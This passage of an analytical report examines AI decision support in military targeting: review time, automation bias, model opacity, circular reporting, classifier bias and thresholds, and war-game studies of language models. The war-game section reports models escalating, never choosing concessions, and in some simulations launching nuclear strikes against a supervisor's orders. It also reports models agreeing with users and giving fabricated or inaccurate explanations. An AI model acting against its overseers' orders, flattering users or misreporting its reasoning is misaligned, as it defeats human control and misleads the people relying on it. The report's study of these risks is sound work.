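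An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who all review the same target have more chances to notice an error than one person does. But if all three come from the same pool of 20 people, each has on average only a third of the time, or 4.8 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day. The real figure would be lower, because people also eat, attend briefings and hand over to the next shift.

Nominations can arrive faster than people review them. If ten reviewers work in parallel around the clock and each spends 14.4 minutes per target, they clear 1,000 targets a day. If 5,000 arrive, 4,000 are left unreviewed that day. The commander can add reviewers or have the software nominate fewer targets. Letting the queue grow works poorly for mobile targets because the information goes out of date. Shortening the reviews is the easiest response because it requires no new staff and gives up no targets, and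 reviewers who can see the queue may do it without being ordered to.

### What hurry does to checking

Amoroso and colleagues give psychological reasons to doubt that a shorter review would be as good as a longer one, though it could be if officers used to waste most of their time. They use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, largely automatic thinking ("System 1") and slower, analytical thinking ("System 2"). When time is short, people tend to accept the answer they reach by fast thinking.

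Two habits of fast thinking matter for targeting. People build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, which Kahneman summarised as "what you see is all there is". They also anchor, which means their final estimate stays close to the first figure or suggestion they met. In the warehouse example, the picture of the trucks and the score of 0.87 are already on the screen, while the list of food depots is in another office. An officer with ninety seconds will judge the trucks without checking the list, and will start her estimate from 0.87.

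Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then changed his mind and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. The story fits the theory, but there are other explanations. He may have lacked time, the software may usually have been right, or he may have had no way to examine the recommendations, since he could see little of why the machine had flagged each target.

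The experimental support is also indirect. Amoroso and colleagues mention tests for automation bias in aviation and other time-critical work, but their military examples are anecdotes. Kahneman's work on hasty judgement is general psychology, so it makes the effect on targeting staff plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

A direct test would have to vary the time limit and the advice separately. Comparable teams of officers would review the same nominations, with known errors planted among them. Some teams would have 14 minutes per target and others 36 seconds. Within each group, half would see the software's recommendation and half only the underlying data. If the hurried officers missed many more errors with the recommendation than without it, hurry would have made them rely on the software. If they did equally badly either way, the problem would be the hurry itself, and removing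 the AI would not help.

Under a short time limit, deferring to the software can be the more accurate choice, which is awkward for critics of AI decision support systems. Suppose an officer with 36 seconds and no software judges 70 per cent of targets correctly, while the software is right about 90 per cent of them. She would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything it recommends, but her approval would add nothing to the outcome. An armed force could therefore improve its accuracy while delegating the decision. Whether it should have imposed the 36-second limit is a separate question that depends heavily on whether the target was about to move.

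### Can faster analysis free time for judgement?

Supporters of AI DSS reply that staff never had time for judgement because they spent it on clerical work. The strongest evidence for this is Cukor's estimate that analysis took up only 3 per cent of his colleagues' time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March 2026 that targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Software that does this work could leave people much more time to think about each target.

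Cukor's figures allow a rough calculation of when that would happen. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes of staff time, including 3 minutes of analysis, and the software reduces the other 97 to nothing. If output per person then rises tenfold, each target gets 10 minutes of analysis, more than three times as much as before. If output rises fiftyfold (the tenfold and fivefold gains multiplied together), each target gets 2 minutes. In the Scarlet Dragon comparison, where 20 people did the work of 2,000, output rises a hundredfold and each target gets 1 minute. The break-even point is a rise of about 33 times, above which people have less time to analyse each target than they had with the old printouts and spreadsheets.

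These inputs are rough, because Cukor was giving an impression in an interview and the productivity figures come from other settings. The calculation also assumes that assembling data involves no judgment, but an analyst who collects the phone records and the images herself may notice that they disagree. Still, the calculation shows that the supporters' argument can be correct for a moderate increase in output and fail for a very large one.

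How the saved time is used then depends on procedure and staffing. To leave time for judgment, a headquarters would have to keep enough reviewers after the software arrived and limit nominations to the number they can examine. It would also need separate procedures for urgent and non-urgent targets, so that reviewers don't have to assess a warehouse as quickly as a launcher. A reviewer should be able to hold a non-urgent target until a drone crew or a liaison officer has answered her question. If commanders rate their teams by the number of targets approved, the teams will use any spare time to approve more targets.

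In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan accepts that AI can support judgement and asks governments to give reviewers enough training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate recommendations critically. She warns that judgement becomes "procedural" when a force measures its success by the speed and scale of targeting. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Pentagon could partly address this concern by publishing review times alongside its output figures.

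### Escalation and nuclear early warning

Speed can also make a conflict harder to contain. Leaders who suspect an attack was an accident need time to investigate, contact the other side and wait for a reply. If forces on both sides respond within minutes, a mistaken strike may provoke a deliberate one before anyone has explained the mistake. This could happen even if the software never showed the tendency to recommend escalation that GZERO Media lists among AI's known weaknesses. Faster analysis might instead prevent a reprisal by establishing sooner that the first strike was a mistake, but only if leaders wait for the result.

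Nuclear early warning is the hardest case because nobody can extend the deadline. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a government has to detect it, decide whether the warning is real and choose a response. Amoroso and colleagues write that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Those powers have not ruled out AI for detecting launches or selecting responses, however. The main argument for using AI in detection, which supporters also make about targeting, is that processing sensor data faster and with fewer errors would leave leaders more of the 30 minutes to think.

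Amoroso and colleagues call the extra time for leaders an illusion, because someone has to check the software's output and that may use up the time gained. If AI shortened detection from six minutes to two, leaders would gain four minutes. An extra three-minute check would leave them one minute better off, but a seven-minute check would leave them three minutes worse off.

They doubt that leaders could skip the check, even with a very accurate system. Suppose, for example, that a real attack happens once in 100,000 days, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days it will give one true alarm and about ten false ones, even though it is right on 99.99 per cent of peaceful days. In a crisis a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be true. Lawyers also disagree about whether international law can excuse a state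 that fires because of a false alarm, honestly believing that it is defending itself.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that checking AI warnings may cancel the time AI saves, which is a weaker claim than the word "illusion" suggests. They give no timings from a real warning centre, and their argument has some other gaps. Officers already check warnings from existing sensors, so only the additional checking counts against AI. A separate crew could do it while leaders were still gathering. AI could also work alongside the present system as a second opinion, and might then expose a false alarm that people had believed.

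How long a check takes depends partly on the kind of mistake the software makes. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who look for inputs that fool AI systems, have found errors that a person would be unlikely to make. An experienced officer may therefore not know which alarms to distrust, and would have to check them all. Each check will also take longer if she cannot find out which sensor readings led the system to report a launch.

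## Can users tell why a system recommends a target?

An officer reviewing a missile warning or a target nomination often sees the system's conclusion but not what it is based on. A system is opaque when a user or reviewer cannot learn how it produced an output, or from what data. The cause may be the model, the data or the institution that runs the system, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

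### The model, the data and the institution

A neural network turns an image into a label using millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set automatically during training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the skill or the time, for example because developers replace it every few weeks. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, perhaps because its inner layers don't match any human concept. Wood and Rebera think nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways.

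Data can be opaque even when the model is simple. A user may not know how old a record is, who collected it or what it leaves out. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA said its map had the wrong label. An outdated record probably led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A newer problem is that developers increasingly train models on synthetic data that other models generated. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, calls this a black box within a black box.

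Armed forces often withhold details of their systems and training data on national security grounds, as Viveros Álvarez notes, and this secrecy also hampers legal inquiries. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson said that no company can see everything the military does with its tools on classified networks. A developer who knows a model's weaknesses may therefore not know what an officer is using it for, and the officer may never hear about those weaknesses.

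### From sensor to screen

In the earlier example, a system nominated a warehouse as a rocket store with a score of 0.87. That case can show how the reasons for a recommendation are lost before it reaches the user.

Suppose a satellite photographs the site every morning. The pictures show trucks at the loading bay, but nothing that happens at night or under the roof. In a study commissioned by the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel writes that if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from the data does not prove that they are absent from the site. A vision model then marks each truck with a box, a label and a score, but omits other labels that scored almost as high, which can matter. In Ukraine, US data showed that some objects that looked like ordinary trucks in Ukrainian data were mobile missile launchers. Manson described this in a radio interview archived under the title of a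 review from the same episode, Fresh Air's *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026).

The phone record loses detail too. A connection to a mast places the phone somewhere in an area that may contain hundreds of buildings. The phone's link to a rocket unit might come from a three-year-old report, and the owner may have sold the phone since. The map may show only a dot labelled "rocket unit".

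Fusion then combines the records. Each source has its own errors, and combining sources can increase the total uncertainty, according to the ICRC study. Users may think the uncertainty has fallen because several sources agree, but sources confirm each other only if they are independent.

Suppose the 0.87 had come from three written reports that rockets had arrived at the warehouse. Before any report, the chance that such a building is a rocket store is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Such a report is three times as likely if the building is a rocket store as if it is not, so each independent report triples the odds.

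| Independent reports | Odds | Probability of a rocket store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

Suppose that all three reports go back to one informant. An intelligence agency wrote down what he said, an allied service repeated it, and a contractor's summary quoted the allied service. The officer has only one report, and the correct figure is 43 per cent. If the software does not record where the later reports came from, it will count three sources and double the probability. In the earlier example, where the harm of a mistake was four times the gain, this would raise the warehouse's probability from far below the threshold of 0.8 to above it. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it is much older than AI. But software that searches more databases will find more copies, and a language model's summary can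 become another copy that later searches find.

The last steps reduce the evidence to a score and a picture, and the display's markings can hide part of the picture. Early users of Project Maven's software had to choose whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, and a solid blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

People handle the information between these steps. In the Kentucky National Guard's account of a field artillery brigade that used Maven, AI filters the data by criteria that users set and passes the results to an intelligence analyst. Operations staff then check the results against the commander's objective before they go to the artillery's own software. Each person can ask the previous one a question. Manson told Hendrix that the decision cycle she examined in 2023 and 2024 had people at six points. With Maven, she said, computers replaced them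 at three points and left a person only supervising at another, so there are fewer people to ask.

Manson reports, without endorsing it, the claim that these systems make decisions easier to trace because every piece of data carries a tag that reviewers can follow. Tags could largely solve the circular reporting problem if they record which report came from which. They would also help an investigator who has weeks to review a decision, but they would be less useful to an officer who has ninety seconds to make one. Tags do not explain why the model weighted the trucks as it did.

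### What explanation tools offer

Developers have built several tools that are supposed to tell users more:

- Highlighted features, often in the form of a heatmap, mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heatmap over the trucks tells the officer where to look, but not why trucks should mean rockets.
- Confidence scores help only if they are well calibrated. For a score of 0.87, this means that about 87 of every 100 nominations with that score are correct, which developers can check only where they know the right answers.
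- Links to sources let the officer open the original image or report. They help her most when they also give its date and origin.
- Written reasons from a language model are the easiest to read, but they may not describe how the output arose.

Manson told Fresh Air that Maven's language model and computer vision are separate tools. If an officer asked the language model why the vision model had marked a truck, the language model could use the image, the label and the score, but normally not the calculation that produced the label and score. Its explanation would fit the available information but might not give the actual reason the truck was marked. A language model that makes the recommendation itself can also give plausible but inaccurate reasons, because it generates them the same way it generates any other text.

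Military advisers told Manson that language models tend to agree with the person asking, so a leading question such as "why is this a rocket store?" may bring back only the evidence in favour. Staff have also complained to her that chatbots fabricated attacks. Officials say they are adding automatic checks for such problems before the user sees an answer, but Manson has not seen these checks at work.

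### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps her reject wrong recommendations without rejecting sound ones. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias.

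Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists AI suggestions on mammograms, some with heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Romeo and Conti also report no significant overall difference between the groups. Naiseh and colleagues tried four types of explanation with 41 participants who screened chemotherapy prescriptions. Offering different types did not significantly improve participants' ability to spot wrong recommendations, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

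Changing the amount of detail in explanations does not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues studied 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and found that explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Cecil and colleagues had 1,403 participants select job candidates and found that complex explanations were harder to process. Vered and colleagues found in two experiments, with 296 and 424 people, that explanations increased unwarranted trust in the system.

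The main exception is an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and will check if the explanation makes it easy enough. Mazes suit this idea well because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Some evidence about targets is similarly easy to check, such as a clear photograph of sacks on a loading bay. A heatmap over a truck, however, doesn't help the officer judge whether the recommendation is right.

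Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with measures that make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who simply received an explanation or a note about uncertainty, and did as well as them when the AI was right. They also liked the system they used less, so choosing a system by user satisfaction would have meant choosing one with which people accepted more wrong recommendations.

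None of these experiments involved choosing targets. Romeo and Conti also left out conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations. Their search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which may have favoured studies designed to look for a problem. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that every explanation helps, but the maze experiment is a reason not to dismiss explanations altogether.

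The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" while seeing little of the system's reasons shows that a soldier can fall into this habit under a real approval procedure, but one anecdote cannot show how common the habit is. GZERO Media's summary of Manson's account also omits how many targets he accepted, how many were wrong and whether anyone checked them after him. We cannot infer that reasons on the screen would have slowed him down, because the radiologists had heatmaps and these sometimes made matters worse.

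### Can a good track record replace reasons?

The ICRC wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" a system's output, partly for legal reasons. It thinks someone who relies on one output alone to decide whether an object is a military objective is unlikely to meet the duty to assess information from all available sources. An officer who cannot question the 0.87 does not know whether it accounts for the list of food depots. Viveros Álvarez goes further and opposes any reliance on these systems for targeting.

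The opposing view is that people sensibly rely on many things they cannot explain. Pilots trust an altimeter because engineers have tested it, though few pilots could explain in detail how it works. An experienced sergeant may sense that something is wrong in a street before she can say what, and a good commander will listen to her. On this view, a system that has proved right in thousands of tests should not have to give reasons as well. The experiments strengthen this argument, since a poor explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

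Wood and Rebera defend a related position, but base it more on the user's character and judgement than on test results. They think soldiers can use an opaque system responsibly if they have well-trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about how it works. In their example, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat. The officer watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy without learning why the software made the mistake.

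The officer in this example does not understand the model, but she can see the evidence. Without the video, she would have had no basis for her judgement. An officer can challenge an output without an explanation of the model if she has other evidence, such as a drone crew's report about the warehouse. The two sides therefore really disagree only about cases where the officer has nothing but the system's track record.

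The comparison with instruments is weaker than it looks. Manson told Hendrix about US forces in Afghanistan in 2001 who used a device to call in a strike after its battery had run out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit them. Users didn't need to understand the electronics to prevent this, but they did need to know about the reset, and they could not have learned about it from a general record of reliability. As for the sergeant, her commander can ask what bothered her and send her back for another look.

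A system's track record also cannot establish whether an attack is legal. In the ICRC study's example, a system correctly detects an enemy soldier, but killing him would be illegal because he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A soldier is *hors de combat* if, for instance, he has surrendered or is wounded and defenceless.

### When the conditions change

A system's track record is least reliable as a guide in situations unlike those in which it was established. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US forces used Maven's vision models to look for Russian tanks in the snow. The models, trained on images from the Middle East, did not produce the detections the forces needed. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that staff gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight, after which the models began detecting objects.

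A model can do well on a test overall and still have such a weakness. Suppose a test contains 950 desert images and 50 snow images, and the model is right on 96 per cent of the desert images (912) and 40 per cent of the snow images (20). Its overall score is 93.2 per cent (932 out of 1,000), but in a winter campaign it would be right only 40 per cent of the time.

Problems with recognising tanks in snow are easy to notice, because everyone can see the snow and, in Ukraine, people knew that a long column of tanks was heading for Kyiv. According to the ICRC study, even subtle differences in how sensors collect data can cause errors. An enemy will also deliberately change its behaviour. Retraining can fix such problems, but it replaces the tested model with a new one, so the old test results no longer apply. Leaving the model alone is also unsafe, since Manson says that algorithms tend to become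 less accurate over time. A track record can therefore justify relying on a system without knowing its reasons only if the record belongs to the current version and comes from conditions close to the present ones. This will often be difficult to establish in a fast-moving war.

A heatmap might have helped the engineers in Ukraine, for example by showing that the model was reacting to snowdrifts. A short warning that the training images contained no snow would have helped an officer more. Writing that warning requires a record of the training data, not an understanding of how the neural network works. Weather is fairly easy to record, but it is much harder to list the kinds of people whom the data leave out or mislabel.

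## How does bias get into the recommendations?

Bias is systematic error that falls unevenly on people, places or options. A gap in the training data causes bias when the resulting mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. A detector that misses one civilian in twenty at random is inaccurate but not biased. One that misses most wheelchair users and almost nobody else is biased, even if its overall error rate is the same.

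Some researchers use "bias" in a more neutral sense. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a self-driving car that drives better in London because it learned from London data. By that definition, a system that looks for one type of enemy tank is also biased, though nobody would want to correct it. Governments that raise bias in talks on military AI are concerned more narrowly with unfair treatment of people because of traits such as ethnicity, gender or class. The definition should also cover the courses of action that software proposes, because it may favour the same kind of action in every crisis.

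SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the longer report that followed in August 2025, describes two ways bias can harm civilians. The software may label a civilian as a threat, or it may fail to detect civilians near a target, so the commander underestimates the harm a strike would do. The report draws on a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so its examples illustrate how bias could arise but don't establish how often it has led to a strike.

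### Where bias enters

Bias can enter with the choice of which data to collect, even if every record is correct. Blanchard and Bruun note that a dataset may accurately list the terrorist cells that a force has targeted in a region and still be skewed, because the force watched some places and groups more closely than others. Suppose two districts have the same population and 100 fighters each, and drones spend 80 per cent of their flying hours over the northern one. If they find fighters in proportion to the hours flown, they might find 40 in the north and 10 in the south. A model trained on these records would estimate that a northerner is four times as likely as a southerner to be a fighter.

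Missing data can also hide civilians. Software that estimates how many people are in an area from phone activity will undercount those without phones. Data from before a war also go out of date. According to figures cited by SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16 per cent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 per cent during conflict. A detector trained on peacetime images may therefore overlook more people as the war goes on.

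Bias can enter when people label the training data. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, warn that the labels behind "kill lists" can contain stereotypes about what a terrorist looks like or believes, such as the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist. Their real-world example is Project Maven, which began by helping to label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind. Bode and Bhila think this should prompt questions about the system, but they do not trace any wrong detection to it.

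Labeled examples are also scarce for rare events such as surrender, which is seldom filmed. If developers teach a model that surrender means raising both arms above the head, it may miss the gestures people use elsewhere, and those people would still appear on the screen as targets.

Proxies cause trouble mainly where fighters wear no uniform. No sensor can measure whether someone belongs to an armed group, so developers use a measurable proxy, such as couriers' routines in Skynet. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the examples of prepaid phone cards, which many migrant workers use, and groups of armed men, who may be hunting or celebrating. Deleting sensitive details such as ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because a model can pick up the same pattern from correlated details, such as a person's district.

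Buildings raise the same difficulty. A weapons depot is military by nature and may have a recognisable shape, but a temporary command post is military only because of how people use it. Software that has to interpret people coming and going could mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a person or object appears on a list. A hunting party that scores 0.6 because its members carry rifles would be listed at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Using one threshold for everybody is unfair if innocent people in one community systematically score higher than innocent people in another.

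Finally, past strikes can become training data. Bode and Bhila describe a loop in which a system repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood, nobody corrects it, and its outputs then feed into later decisions. Such a loop may never correct itself. In the example of the two districts, if the headquarters allocates next month's flying hours according to last month's finds, the north gets 80 per cent again and the drones again find 40 fighters there and 10 in the south. The records seem to confirm the original allocation, although the districts are identical. Mistaken strikes can also add false examples to the data. If a force kills a farmer and records him as a fighter, the next version of the model is trained on him as an example of a fighter.

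### From an error rate to a list of people

Even a classifier that treats every group alike can put far more civilians than fighters on a list. Suppose an armed force screens a region with one million adults, of whom 2 per cent (20,000) are fighters. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 18,000 fighters (0.9 × 20,000) and 49,000 others (0.05 × 980,000). Only about 27 per cent of the 67,000 people on the list are fighters.

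The classifier labels 94.9 per cent of the population correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would label 98 per cent correctly. There are 49 non-fighters for every fighter, and this rarity of real cases makes the classifier's flags unreliable, as it does with warnings of a nuclear attack. The classifier would do much better at a camp where 500 of 1,000 people were fighters. It would flag 450 fighters and 25 others, so about 95 per cent of the people on its list would be fighters. Because fighters are much rarer in the region, a good result at the camp would be a very poor guide to how the classifier would perform there.

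Changing the threshold changes how often both kinds of mistake occur. The "original" row below repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same million people.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Fighters as a share of the list | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19,400 (97%) | 147,000 (15%) | 12% | 600 |
| Original | 18,000 (90%) | 49,000 (5%) | 27% | 2,000 |
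| High | 14,000 (70%) | 9,800 (1%) | 59% | 6,000 |
| Very high | 10,000 (50%) | 980 (0.1%) | 91% | 10,000 |

Raising the threshold from the original level to the high one removes 39,200 innocent people from the list but misses another 4,000 fighters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the fighters are likely to do and how the force uses the list. A list that is 27 per cent fighters might be defensible for deciding where to look more closely, although surveillance also harms people, but it would be indefensible as a list of people to attack. Even the very high threshold leaves 980 innocent people on the list.

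The choice of threshold therefore belongs to a commander, who has the authority to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and has to answer for the result. A developer who picks the threshold with the best test score makes the same choice without that authority, and perhaps without knowing what the list is for. Even when a commander chooses the threshold, international humanitarian law still requires a judgement about whether each person on the list is a lawful target. This applies to any software that picks individuals out of a population, including Israel's Lavender.

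So far the errors have fallen evenly. Now suppose 100,000 of the 980,000 non-fighters are migrant workers with prepaid phones, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of them but only 3.3 per cent of the other 880,000. It still wrongly flags about 49,000 people, an overall error rate of 5 per cent. But migrant workers, who are about a tenth of the non-fighters, now account for 20,000 of those errors, or about 41 per cent. A commander who sees only the overall rate cannot tell whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated on one group.

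### Do language models lean towards escalation?

A language model that helps draft courses of action can be biased towards certain options. Researchers test for this by having models play countries in a simulated crisis. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models control eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, with 27 actions to choose from. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that study escalated at first, and that the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models did so. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

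In another study from that year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to both language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Developers have since replaced the models in those studies, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results when they tested 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models differed widely on another benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

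*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. In 21 simulated nuclear crises, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) each led a fictional nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then acted simultaneously. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

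At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen severe but lesser actions: a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a choice with a more extreme one turned these into all-out war.

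GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave the model a high threshold for escalation that time pressure can overcome, though he cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training details. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference.

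The choice of model also mattered. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in the same scenario, and their game ended after 16 turns.

This inconsistency may be as troublesome for a headquarters as the escalation. If one staff officer tells the model that the commander must decide by dawn and another leaves this out, they may get very different recommendations about the same crisis, and neither will see the other's. Changing the supplier of the language model could also change the advice, even if the screen looks the same.

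The games provide much less evidence about whether models tend to agree with their users, because each of Payne's models played the leader and had no user to please. Military advisers told Manson that language models tend to agree with the person asking, but that is testimony rather than measurement. A direct test would give a model the same crisis file on behalf of two commanders, one who has said he wants to strike and one who has said he wants to wait, and compare the options it offers them.

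### What can a simulation show?

Payne's percentages are not forecasts. He notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his games had fictional states, simplified capabilities and conditions for victory. A player who is supposed to win will take more risks than a government that also wants to survive. The prompts also encouraged risk. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones can noticeably change the percentages.

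A military system would give the model different instructions and data, and might block some of its answers. Officers would also read its advice before anyone acted on it and might reject it, but a simulation without officers cannot show how often that would happen.

Simulations are better suited to comparisons. A buyer learns something useful if one model escalates far more than another in the same scenario under the same rules, or if one added sentence changes a model's choice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's design to legal risk and varies the region of the crisis, which could show whether a model accepts more civilian harm in some regions than in others.

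The absence of concessions in Payne's games is probably the finding most relevant to decision support. As with software that filters detections, an officer can reject an aggressive option on her screen but may not notice that a pause or a concession is missing. Payne's games did not test whether models also leave out such options when they advise rather than play.

### Are human targeters any less biased?

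Defenders of AI DSS can fairly reply that people are biased too. Long before AI, some drone operations treated men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets, which Blanchard and Bruun cite as a well-studied example. Such a rule, whose error rate nobody published, is a crude classifier with a single proxy.

Software is also easier to test than an analyst. An evaluator can submit the same file twice, changing only whether the phone is prepaid or on contract, and see whether the score changes. An analyst given both files would remember the first. If the evaluator finds a problem, the developer can retrain the model and every headquarters receives the correction, whereas an armed force has to retrain analysts one by one.

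The reply holds when evaluators know the right answers, have enough examples from each group and test under conditions like those of actual use. Evaluators can meet these requirements for a system that recognises tanks, because people can inspect a tank and photograph it in different places and seasons. The requirements are often impossible to meet when the system has to identify fighters without uniforms. If a force records everyone it kills as a fighter, the measured error rate will be close to zero.

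A system's error rate for a small group is hard to measure, even when the correct answers are known. If a test set contains ten wheelchair users and the system misses three of them, the measured miss rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Collecting more examples would help, but it means watching the local population more closely, which SIPRI's experts warn intrudes on people's privacy.

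Limited access to training data is a further obstacle, because companies treat it as a trade secret. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted doubt that anyone can audit machine-learning systems adequately. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system without seeing its training data, but it is unclear how many others would insist on this. *Falling under the radar* (Bode 2024) argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical corrections alone are not enough. Correcting the data on an underrepresented group would not change a commander's belief that everyone in a district supports the enemy.

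Whether biased output leads to a breach of IHL depends partly on whether the force could reasonably have foreseen the bias, and SIPRI notes that negligence may be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. A force can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the bias once a test has shown that the system flags migrant workers too often.

In practice, armed forces combine biased analysts with biased machines, and the result depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers check all 67,000 people on the original list and approve 90 per cent of the real fighters (16,200). If the reviewers work from independent information and wrongly approve only 20 per cent of the others, 9,800 innocent people remain and fighters make up 62 per cent of the list. If they share the assumption behind the proxy, for example that prepaid phones belong to fighters, they might wrongly approve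 80 per cent. Then 39,200 innocent people remain, and the share of fighters rises only from 27 to 29 per cent.

A model trained on data from the reviewers' own organisation is likely to share their assumptions. An analyst who already distrusts a district may see a high score as independent support for her suspicion, although the score partly repeats the suspicions of the colleagues who labelled the training data. If she approves the target, her decision may become another training label. Bode and Bhila cite evidence that people may also adopt a system's bias and keep repeating it after they stop using the system, so switching it off would not necessarily remove the bias.

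Careful checking would also be slow. At 40 minutes per person, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day would need about 186 days to check 67,000 names. Reviewers prone to automation bias would also be less likely to look for biased entries.

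## Do users trust the advice too much or too little?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a user relies on a system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Automation bias means relying on the system too much, as when a reviewer passes biased entries without looking at them, while algorithm aversion means relying on it too little, which also does harm when users reject sound recommendations. Researchers usually cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of automation bias and the USS *Vincennes* air defence accident of 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion.

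Each recommendation that a person reviews ends in one of four ways. The numbers in the table are for 1,000 nominations from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. The reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong nominations and 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Sound strike (855) | Missed target (45) |
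| Advice is wrong | Wrongful strike (40) | Error caught (60) |

A well-calibrated user varies her reliance with the case. For example, she would rely on a vision model trained on desert images in the desert but hardly at all in the snow. Accepting the right number of recommendations is not enough. The officer who refused 10 of 100 nominations at random accepted 90 per cent of them, matching the system's accuracy, but on average she made 18 errors, while accepting everything would have produced 10.

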